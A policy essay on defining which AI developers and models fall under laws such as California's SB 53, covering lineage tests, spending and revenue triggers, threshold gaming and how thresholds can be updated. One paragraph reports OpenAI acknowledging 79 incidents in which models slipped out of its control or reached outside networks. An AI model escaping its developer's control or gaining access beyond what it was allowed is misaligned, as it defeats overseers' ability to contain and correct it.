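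A regulator that can obtain the weights can better tell whether one model was derived from another. Two networks that start from different random numbers normally end up with unrelated weights, even if they train on the same text. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used this fact to compare all 210 pairs among 21 open models, and correctly identified every related pair. Another version of their test could identify which parts of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B remained after it was pruned to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

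Comparing weights would not connect C's model to B's, because C trained a new network. Evidence of distillation has to come from somewhere else, such as B's records of how its model was used. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic could see these exchanges because it ran the model. If B had published its weights, C could have generated all its examples on its own computers, and B would have no record of them.

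Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had no independent technical way to check whether developers had used distillation or fine-tuning to get around a compute threshold. A duty to declare a model's parent and teacher models would help when developers are honest, and would let regulators punish those caught lying. If the teacher left no trace in the weights and no logs were kept, as with C's model, regulators would have to test what the model can do.

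## Should the law classify developers instead of models?

A developer-based definition puts duties on companies because of their own properties, such as high revenue or research spending, whichever models they make. A company remains the same company when it fine-tunes, distils or merges its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that developer-based definitions should be the main way to decide who must follow rules on frontier AI.

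### Risks that belong to the company

Some of the dangers they list have little to do with any model's properties. A developer might guard a powerful new training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to prevent such things. Other dangers come from combining models. Suppose a company has a highly capable agent that knows nothing about making biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has this knowledge. Each might pass a test on its own, but the two together could be dangerous.

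The Hugging Face break-in also began with how a company ran a test. In November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor that testing adequately. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), OpenAI has since acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or they gained access to outside networks. No court has ruled on the allegation, but so many incidents at one company suggest a problem with its testing practices, which a regulator would not find by examining one model.

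Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast how US regulators treat drugs and banks. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, because what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill more dangerous. They supervise banks as institutions, because a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. The bank comparison works well for a chatbot that a company runs on its own computers and updates constantly, but less well for an open model, which is more like the pill once people have downloaded it.

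Classifying developers also makes it less important to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. SB 53 leaves it to each large developer to explain when a modified model needs a new report. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have companies report at regular intervals on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in anything they are training, storing or running, and disclose especially risky decisions between reports. SB 53 already takes this approach to large developers' internal use of their models, normally requiring summaries of risk every three months.

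A developer-based trigger also doesn't give companies a reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities, as a capability-based definition does.

### The billion-dollar trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Spending counts only if it goes towards models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, with adaptability or reasoning at least comparable to a typical person's. A carmaker could therefore spend $3 billion on self-driving software and stay outside the category. This addresses the concern in the California Report about catching established firms that are only experimenting with AI, but not the concern about missing small ones such as DeepSeek.

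A company can't easily escape a trigger based on its total spending by changing how it trains models. If it learns to make the same model with a third of the compute, it will probably spend the savings on more research, so its total spending will stay about the same. Moving money from pre-training to reinforcement learning doesn't change the total either. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect legislators to update such a trigger less often than a compute threshold, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do. They estimate that five to ten US companies are at the frontier.

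Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the $1 billion figure only as an illustration, and it looks high. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations, California's threshold, would cost about $35 million in 2026. At that price, a laboratory could spend $500 million on one training run about fourteen times that size, and another $400 million on staff and experiments, without reaching $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan also suggest counting only spending on compute, or combining a spending test with a compute threshold.

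Companies might try to divide their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and that the manoeuvre would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. But their sample wording doesn't include such a test, so read literally, it would miss a group with three subsidiaries that each spent $400 million. A statute should expressly combine the spending of related companies, as SB 53 does with revenue.

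### How California's revenue line rose

In early July 2025, SB 53 defined a "large developer" by compute alone, as anyone who had trained at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The duties covered that developer's foundation models in general, including smaller ones, but the developer could leave a model out of its safety protocol if it explained why the model posed no material catastrophic risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a similar hybrid, in which one model above the threshold subjects the whole company to regulation.

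That month, legislators added a second condition, annual gross revenue above $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, explains that the California Report had found compute alone an imperfect basis for deciding whom to cover, and that the committee wanted to spare smaller start-ups. The committee took the $100 million figure from a transparency framework that Anthropic had recently published.

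Amendments on September 5 raised the threshold to $500 million and created the current two tiers. In its analysis that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the increase was one of several changes made "to address opposition concerns", and that the tiers put the stricter duties on companies with more resources. The committee did not explain why it should be $500 million rather than, say, $300 million. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the law was weaker after the technology industry lobbied. Anthropic supported the amended bill, writing that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens.

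The same amendments excluded models below the compute threshold. This may have mattered more than the revenue threshold, since most of 2026's Claude models fell below the compute threshold. SB 53 now uses the developer's size only to narrow a category of models, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan would use it to cover everything a large developer does.

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about a new frontier model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Only large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The committee's analysis describes civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only for large developers, so smaller ones apparently face no fine if they ignore their duties.

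### Three developers

A supermarket chain, a start-up and a laboratory inside a larger group show how much the choice of test matters. The start-up appears twice because its status in California depends on how efficiently it trains its models.

| Developer | SB 53 | $1 billion research trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarket chain: revenue $40 billion, AI research $50 million, shopping assistant trained with 10^24 operations | No duties | Not covered |
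| Start-up: revenue $30 million, AI research $1.5 billion, very capable model trained with 2 × 10^26 | Basic duties | Covered |
| The same start-up, with an equally capable model trained with 6 × 10^25 | No duties | Covered |
| Laboratory: revenue $20 million, AI research $600 million, model trained with 2 × 10^26; its parent group has revenue of $50 billion and spends another $700 million on similar research | Full duties | Covered only if the law adds up the group's spending |

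Revenue alone would have brought in the supermarket chain, but SB 53 applies its compute test first.

A revenue threshold works worst for the start-up, because an AI laboratory can raise billions from investors before it sells much. The threshold also applies to the preceding year's revenue, so if the start-up earned $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027, it would not become a large developer until January 2028. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger avoids this delay by including planned spending, but a regulator would then need evidence of the company's plans.

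The laboratory counts as large because SB 53 adds its affiliates' revenue to its own. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines an affiliate as anyone who directly or indirectly controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. The definitions leave "control" undefined, so a technology company that owned 30% of the laboratory and supplied all its chips might or might not qualify. If the group sold the laboratory to its employees, the laboratory could eventually drop out of the large tier even if its model stayed the same.

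SB 53 adds up affiliates' revenue but not their compute. Suppose two subsidiaries of one group each carry out half of a training run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations. On a literal reading, neither has used enough compute to be a frontier developer, so the group's revenue doesn't matter. A court might well disregard such an obvious arrangement, but the Legislature could close the gap by applying the affiliate rule to compute too.

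### The five fastest laboratories

On December 7, 2026, Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. The Information's *California Lawmakers to Unveil Pacing Bills; NSA May Restrict Cryptography Research* had described Becker's bill as the Legislature's main bill for slowing AI development. The act would cap the share of its computing power a company can devote to "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build more capable successors, and make companies wait before using new models internally to train others. The state's emergency services office would review both limits every quarter. Companies would also publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing between safety and new capabilities, and independent evaluators would check those reports.

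A cap on a company's share of computing has to apply to developers, because a single model has no research budget to divide. Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, but did not name them. Neither Focal News nor Becker's announcement, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, gives a rule for choosing them.

"Fastest" needs a definition, because the fastest laboratory may not be the most advanced. If laboratory A's best model goes from 160 to 174 points on a capability index in a year and laboratory B's goes from 120 to 150, B has moved about twice as fast, but A is still well ahead. The bill might instead rank companies by how much compute they use for self-improvement, since that is what it would limit. Officials would then also need figures from companies outside the top five to determine which companies belonged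 in it.

Regulating only the top five companies would keep the work manageable for the state, but it would exempt the sixth, however dangerous its research. Companies also couldn't be sure of their status without knowing what their rivals were doing, which fits poorly with California's stated aim of letting developers know early whether a definition applies. The list could also be unstable, because if the cap slowed the top five, the sixth might overtake one of them, and the displaced company could then speed up again. Legislators could reduce this problem by keeping a company on the list for a year or two after it left the top five.

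### Small, foreign and open developers

Revenue is a poor guide to danger, since a laboratory that earns $600 million is not obviously more dangerous than one that earns $400 million. Defenders of the revenue test can answer that SB 53 uses revenue to judge which companies can afford a duty, and compute to measure danger roughly. Cost is a good reason to exempt a small company from an expensive annual audit, but a weaker reason to excuse a company that can afford $35 million of computing from summarizing its risk assessments.

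The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued in September 2025 that SB 53 should "focus on model risk, not developer size", because small companies can build dangerous models too. They wrote that the bill left these companies out, although the bill gave them the basic duties. Their objection is a reason to extend the full duties to more small companies.

Newsom had made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He warned that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also concentrates on expensive models and imposes its main duties only on companies with high revenue. SB 53's lighter duties make it cheaper to comply with, but they don't address the risk from smaller models that he had warned about.

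Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a law aimed at the largest developers may not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread to many developers. They still think it would be necessary, because the most advanced companies will have risks of their own. They admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. A second category might work if only a few companies behind the frontier had the dangerous ability. They think limits on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation, so they put more trust in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

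SB 53 includes a finding that smaller companies' models may come to pose catastrophic risk. The July version also required the Attorney General to report promptly to the Legislature if he determined that less well-resourced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, and to propose a way to manage it. He could not add those developers to the category himself. The enacted law keeps the finding but drops the reporting duty, so the Legislature may not hear from any official if that risk emerges.

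Foreign developers are hard to regulate under any definition, and a definition based on money makes it harder. Anyone can download a foreign company's open model and test it, but the company's research spending may appear only in private accounts that California has no power to inspect.

Open weights also limit what a developer can do after release. In July 2025, the committee proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut a model down, but only if they keep control of their models, because nobody can recall copies that other people hold. Before an open model is released, a developer-based law can still require the company to test it, protect it from theft and justify publishing it. But suppose the company spends $1.5 billion on research in 2027, publishes a model, and cuts its spending to $300 million in 2028 and 2029. By 2029 it has left the category, while thousands of people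 may still be running the model. For several years after release, the law could at least require the company to warn users about newly discovered flaws, whatever its spending.

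## What happens when developers adapt and the technology moves?

A company can leave a developer-based category by cutting its research spending, and companies can leave most other categories too. A definition can also fail when nobody is trying to avoid it, because the technology changes while the definition stays the same.

### Why firms stop just below a line

Suppose a company is choosing between a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which would produce a frontier model under California law, and one of 9.9 × 10^25, which would not. The company expects the larger model to earn $6 million more, after the cost of the extra computing. It will train the larger model if frontier status only requires publishing a report that costs $500,000, but the smaller one if it brings $20 million of outside testing and delay.

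A developer planning a training run slightly above a compute threshold loses very little capability by stopping just below it. If each tenfold increase in compute cuts the removable part of a model's loss by 11%, the smaller run leaves that part only about 1% higher than planned. For a company that had planned to use 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold, it would be 12% higher, so that company is much less likely to hold back. Heavy regulatory duties should therefore produce a cluster of models just below the threshold and a gap just above it.

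This pattern appears in the sizes of French companies. French labour law requires a firm with 50 employees to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and share profits with its staff, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records from 1995 to 2007 and found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50. About 12% of firms stayed at 49 for two years running, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52.

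They estimated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. For a firm that has just reached 50 employees, the total is only about a fifth of one worker's annual wage, but in their model a firm gains by crossing the line only if it can grow to about 59 employees. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. In the second case, nearly all of the loss comes from compliance costs and only 0.02% of GDP is lost because firms are the wrong size, so a conspicuous cluster of firms below the line may do little damage.

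Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, think that many of these firms did not stay small. The tax records contain the number of employees each firm declared. When the researchers recalculated firm sizes from payroll records, the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms declaring too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Declared size also seemed to determine compliance, since the share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% once the declared number passed 49. Garicano and colleagues had also checked payroll data and still found a break at 50, though a less clear one, so the two groups disagree about how much of the spike is real.

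An AI developer could likewise avoid a compute threshold by training a smaller, less capable model or by counting fewer operations for the same model. The French data suggest that regulators should check what companies declare against records the companies keep for another reason. Payroll records are hard to falsify because social security contributions depend on them, and false entries bring heavy fines. For developers that rent their chips, cloud bills could serve the same purpose.

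### Chips designed to fit the rule

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. Nvidia then sold China modified versions of its two leading AI chips, the A100 and H100 (Fortune, 2023). The modified A100, called the A800, exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. An Nvidia spokesperson said the A800 met the government's "clear test" and could not be programmed to exceed the limit, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronews (2022). About a month after the rules came out, at least two major Chinese server makers were already offering the chip.

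This was legal, and unlike an under-reporting French firm, Nvidia had really changed its product. But the change did little to serve the rule's purpose. US officials concluded that such chips could provide "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A chip was restricted only if it exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could avoid the restriction by lowering whichever property mattered less to its customers.

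The government revised the test in October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that the test would drop interconnect speed and add "performance density", a chip's total processing performance divided by its area in square millimetres. A datacentre chip now needed a full licence if its performance was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.

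Density makes it harder to avoid the rule by selling smaller chips. Suppose a chip has a performance of 5,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres, for a density of 6.25. If the designer cuts it in half, each half has a performance of 2,500, well below 4,800, but its density is still 6.25 because its area has also halved, so it still needs a licence. The designer could lower the density to 5.8 by spreading the same performance over 430 square millimetres, but less dense chips usually use more energy and cost more to train models on. An exporter would also have to notify the government before sending that chip to China, because the new rules created a notification tier just below the licensing threshold.

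CSET explains that officials probably wanted to lower the performance threshold to 1,600, but that doing only this would have covered gaming chips and discontinued datacentre chips. So they also added a use-based test of whether the manufacturer designed or marketed the chip for datacentres. The most powerful gaming chips still require notification, which limits what a manufacturer can gain by calling a datacentre chip a gaming chip.

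Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, to comply with the existing rules. In 2025 the bureau restricted it through private letters to particular manufacturers, and Nvidia reported that it could not ship $2.5 billion worth of H20 chips. The government later became willing to license them again, according to HSF Kramer's *Chipmakers confirm new US export licensing approach consistent with US-China framework agreement*.

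In January 2026 the government relaxed its licence review for chips with a performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) notes that the rule names the Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X as examples and seems narrowly tailored to them. In 2022, by contrast, a company had adapted its chip to fit the existing threshold.

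Chinese companies could also avoid the export rules by renting restricted chips from foreign cloud providers. CSET pointed out this gap in 2023 and expected the government to address it within about a year. *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* (Haslam, 2026) reported that the bureau did not issue a rule on remote access until November 2026. The rule gives the Commerce Secretary wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, according to *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* (Wang, 2026).

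### Has any AI developer done this?

Nobody has publicly documented an AI developer holding a model below a compute threshold to avoid legal duties. Casper and colleagues designed their accounting principles partly to reduce such gaming, and the AI company Cohere warns in *The Limits of Thresholds* that thresholds could encourage it, but neither reports a case.

That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Economists could see a cluster among French firms because they had records on hundreds of thousands of them. Only a few developers train models near 10^26 operations, and most keep their totals secret. The incentive has also been small, because California's duties are mostly disclosures and have applied for less than a year.

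Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models were below California's threshold. More efficient training explains this better than an attempt to avoid the law, because Anthropic proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers, which would probably bring many of those models into the category.

A regulator would also find it hard to prove a developer's motive. Ansari cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify four ways to build a highly capable model below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a trained model into a larger one, or have a model do far more computing for each answer than would normally be worthwhile. The first three can save money on training, so developers have good reasons to use them even where no law applies.

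### How to make avoidance less attractive

Legislators can replace one large jump in duties with several smaller ones. In the example of the two training runs, suppose legislators divide the $20 million of duties into four steps of $5 million each, at 10^26, 2 × 10^26, 4 × 10^26 and 8 × 10^26 operations. The company now pays $5 million to earn $6 million more, so it trains the larger model. Some evidence for this comes from Portugal, whose labour laws have many size thresholds. Garicano and colleagues note that Portuguese firm sizes show no clear cluster like the French one, although the two countries differ in other ways.

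A second remedy is to combine tests so that a developer can't escape the rules by changing one property that is easy to change. Requiring both of two tests to be met may be acceptable when both properties are hard to change. California's full duties apply only to companies that meet both a compute test and a revenue test. No company would give up $100 million in sales to avoid publishing a safety framework, but it might well train a model with slightly less compute, which would be enough to escape those duties. A law that covered models exceeding *either* a compute threshold or a score on a hacking test would still cover that model if it were good enough at hacking.

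Export officials also add up the performance of all the chips on one circuit board, so a manufacturer can't avoid the limit by placing several weaker chips side by side. A compute threshold needs a similar rule for training that a company divides among subsidiaries or successive versions of a model.

Officials can also have the power to designate products below the threshold, as the European Commission does for models below 10^25 FLOP. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 then can't be sure of avoiding designation, so it has less reason to stop there. The drawback, as with the H20, is that a company may design a product to comply with the published rules and still be unable to sell it. Officials could reduce that risk by publishing the grounds for designation in advance and letting companies ask about a product before they build it.

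Between 2001 and 2019, France also delayed the duties until a firm had exceeded the threshold for at least 12 months in the previous three years, and then gave the firm another year to comply. A similar delay would suit a test based on revenue, which can rise briefly and fall again, but not one based on training compute, which never falls and which companies plan in advance.

### Five ways to move a line

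A definition can become outdated even after its gaps are closed. In their 2025 study of the EU's threshold, Erben and colleagues wrote that their recommendations "would likely have been different" a year earlier, because reasoning models had since changed how developers used compute.

| Method | Speed | Legal certainty | Exposure to lobbying | Used so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New statute | Months to years | High | High | Yes, in New York in March 2026 |
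| Delegated act or agency rule | Months | High once published | Moderate | Yes for US chip limits, but not for the EU's 10^25 |
| Annual recommendation, then a statute | A year or more | High | High | Not yet |
| Formula | Automatic | Depends on public data | High at drafting, lower later | Not for any compute threshold in EU, US state or Korean law |
| Case-by-case designation | Days or weeks | Low | High, and often in private | Yes, for chips and for two Anthropic models |

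A new statute gives companies a clear text, and legislators have to defend it in public. New York replaced its definition about three months after the governor signed the original, but no company had to comply with the original yet. When legislators take up a bill to change one number, they can also change other parts of the law. When California legislators narrowed the scope of SB 53, they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Supporters of a lower compute threshold might therefore hesitate to reopen the law.

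Article 51(3) lets the European Commission change the thresholds for systemic risk through a delegated act, which changes certain details of an EU law without a new vote on the whole law. Parliament and the Council can block the change, but they normally have only three months to object, or six if one of them asks for more time. The Center for Data Innovation considers this power an advantage over California's law. But the Commission can also decline to use it, and the threshold was still 10^25 in September 2026 despite requests to change it.

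The closest American example is the export rule on chips, because the Bureau of Industry and Security can amend its own regulations. The bureau replaced its 2022 test in about a year, and the new test took effect 30 days after publication, with another month left for public comment. At the time, the Biden administration expected to update the rules every year. The 2026 changes show that such rules can be loosened as easily as tightened, so a quick procedure does not guarantee that the test will match the danger as it changes.

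California's SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models with the power to update which models the bill covered, and early versions of SB 53 gave the Attorney General a similar power over which developers it covered. Neither provision became law, so the Department of Technology can only recommend changes.

The first deadline in the State of California's schedule for the department to recommend a new threshold is January 1, 2027. If it recommends one that day and legislators follow the timetable of SB 53, which the governor signed in September and which took effect the next January, the new threshold would apply from January 2028. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, the threshold would by then be three times too high for the department's purpose. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which generally favours the law, doubts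 whether the department can persuade the Legislature at all.

California's choice has a democratic justification. Moving the threshold changes which companies have legal duties, and voters can remove legislators more easily than the staff of a technology department. A compromise would let officials move the threshold within statutory limits, such as 10^25 to 10^27 operations, and give the Legislature a few months to reject the change.

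Case-by-case designation is the fastest method. The government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable three days after their release. Miller & Chevalier, a law firm, reports that export officials increasingly use private letters, which impose a licence requirement on the recipient as soon as they "inform" it of a risk. Because the letters are private, rivals can't learn from them what the government will allow. The recipient can also bargain directly with officials, and outsiders may never find out whether a later reversal reflected new evidence or lobbying.

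### A line that moves by formula

A formula can change a legal threshold without a new decision each time. Suppose a law covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. This example starts with a largest run of 10^27 operations in 2026 and assumes that this figure grows fourfold each year. The last column also assumes that training becomes three times as efficient each year.

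| Year | Largest known run | Legal line | Model M (2 × 10^26) | Compute needed with 2026 methods to match a new model at the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^27 | 10^26 | Covered | 10^26 |
| 2027 | 4 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^26 | Not covered | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 1.6 × 10^27 | Not covered | 1.4 × 10^28 |
| 2029 | 6.4 × 10^28 | 6.4 × 10^27 | Not covered | 1.7 × 10^29 |

The category stays narrow because it includes only developers that can afford a training run at least a tenth the size of the largest. That suits a regulator that can examine only a few companies, and it fits Erben and colleagues' advice to cover only the most advanced models.

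But the formula also releases models that are as dangerous as before. If the largest run grows by a factor of g each year and the law covers models within a factor of k of it, even the largest model of the day leaves the category after

t = log k / log g

years. With k = 10 and g = 4, that is about 1.7 years, or 20 months. Model M started much closer to the line and leaves after six months, although nothing about it has changed. New models escape too. By 2027, a developer could stay just below the line with a model more capable than the largest training run of 2026 could have produced. The same thing happens with relative tests of capability.

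Widening the factor only postpones the problem. If the law covered models within a factor of 100 of the largest, that model would stay covered for 3.3 years, but the category would start at 10^25 operations and include many more models. A better remedy, as with relative capability tests, is to remove a model from the category only after officials find that it is no longer dangerous. That would keep M in the category, but covering new models below the threshold would still require a separate capability test or a power to designate them.

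The word "known" also causes trouble. Companies rarely publish their compute, and outsiders overestimated the figures for Claude. If the largest run used 3 × 10^26 operations but officials believed it used 10^27, they would set the line more than three times too high. A very large run can also exempt other models, including the developer's own. A developer that trains one model with 4 × 10^27 operations raises the line to 4 × 10^26, which exempts its own model trained with 3 × 10^26. Its rivals can't tell before training whether their models will be covered. Regulators could require confidential reports of large runs and announce the line once a year, fixed for the following year.

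A formula could instead lower the line as training becomes more efficient, to keep covering models of the same ability. Legislators would have to write the rate of efficiency improvement into the law, and nobody knows that rate well. After three years, the fastest rate in Epoch AI's plausible range would put the line 25 times lower than the slowest rate would. Officials would still need to revise the rate when better evidence appeared, so this kind of formula can reduce the number of decisions they have to make, but not to zero.
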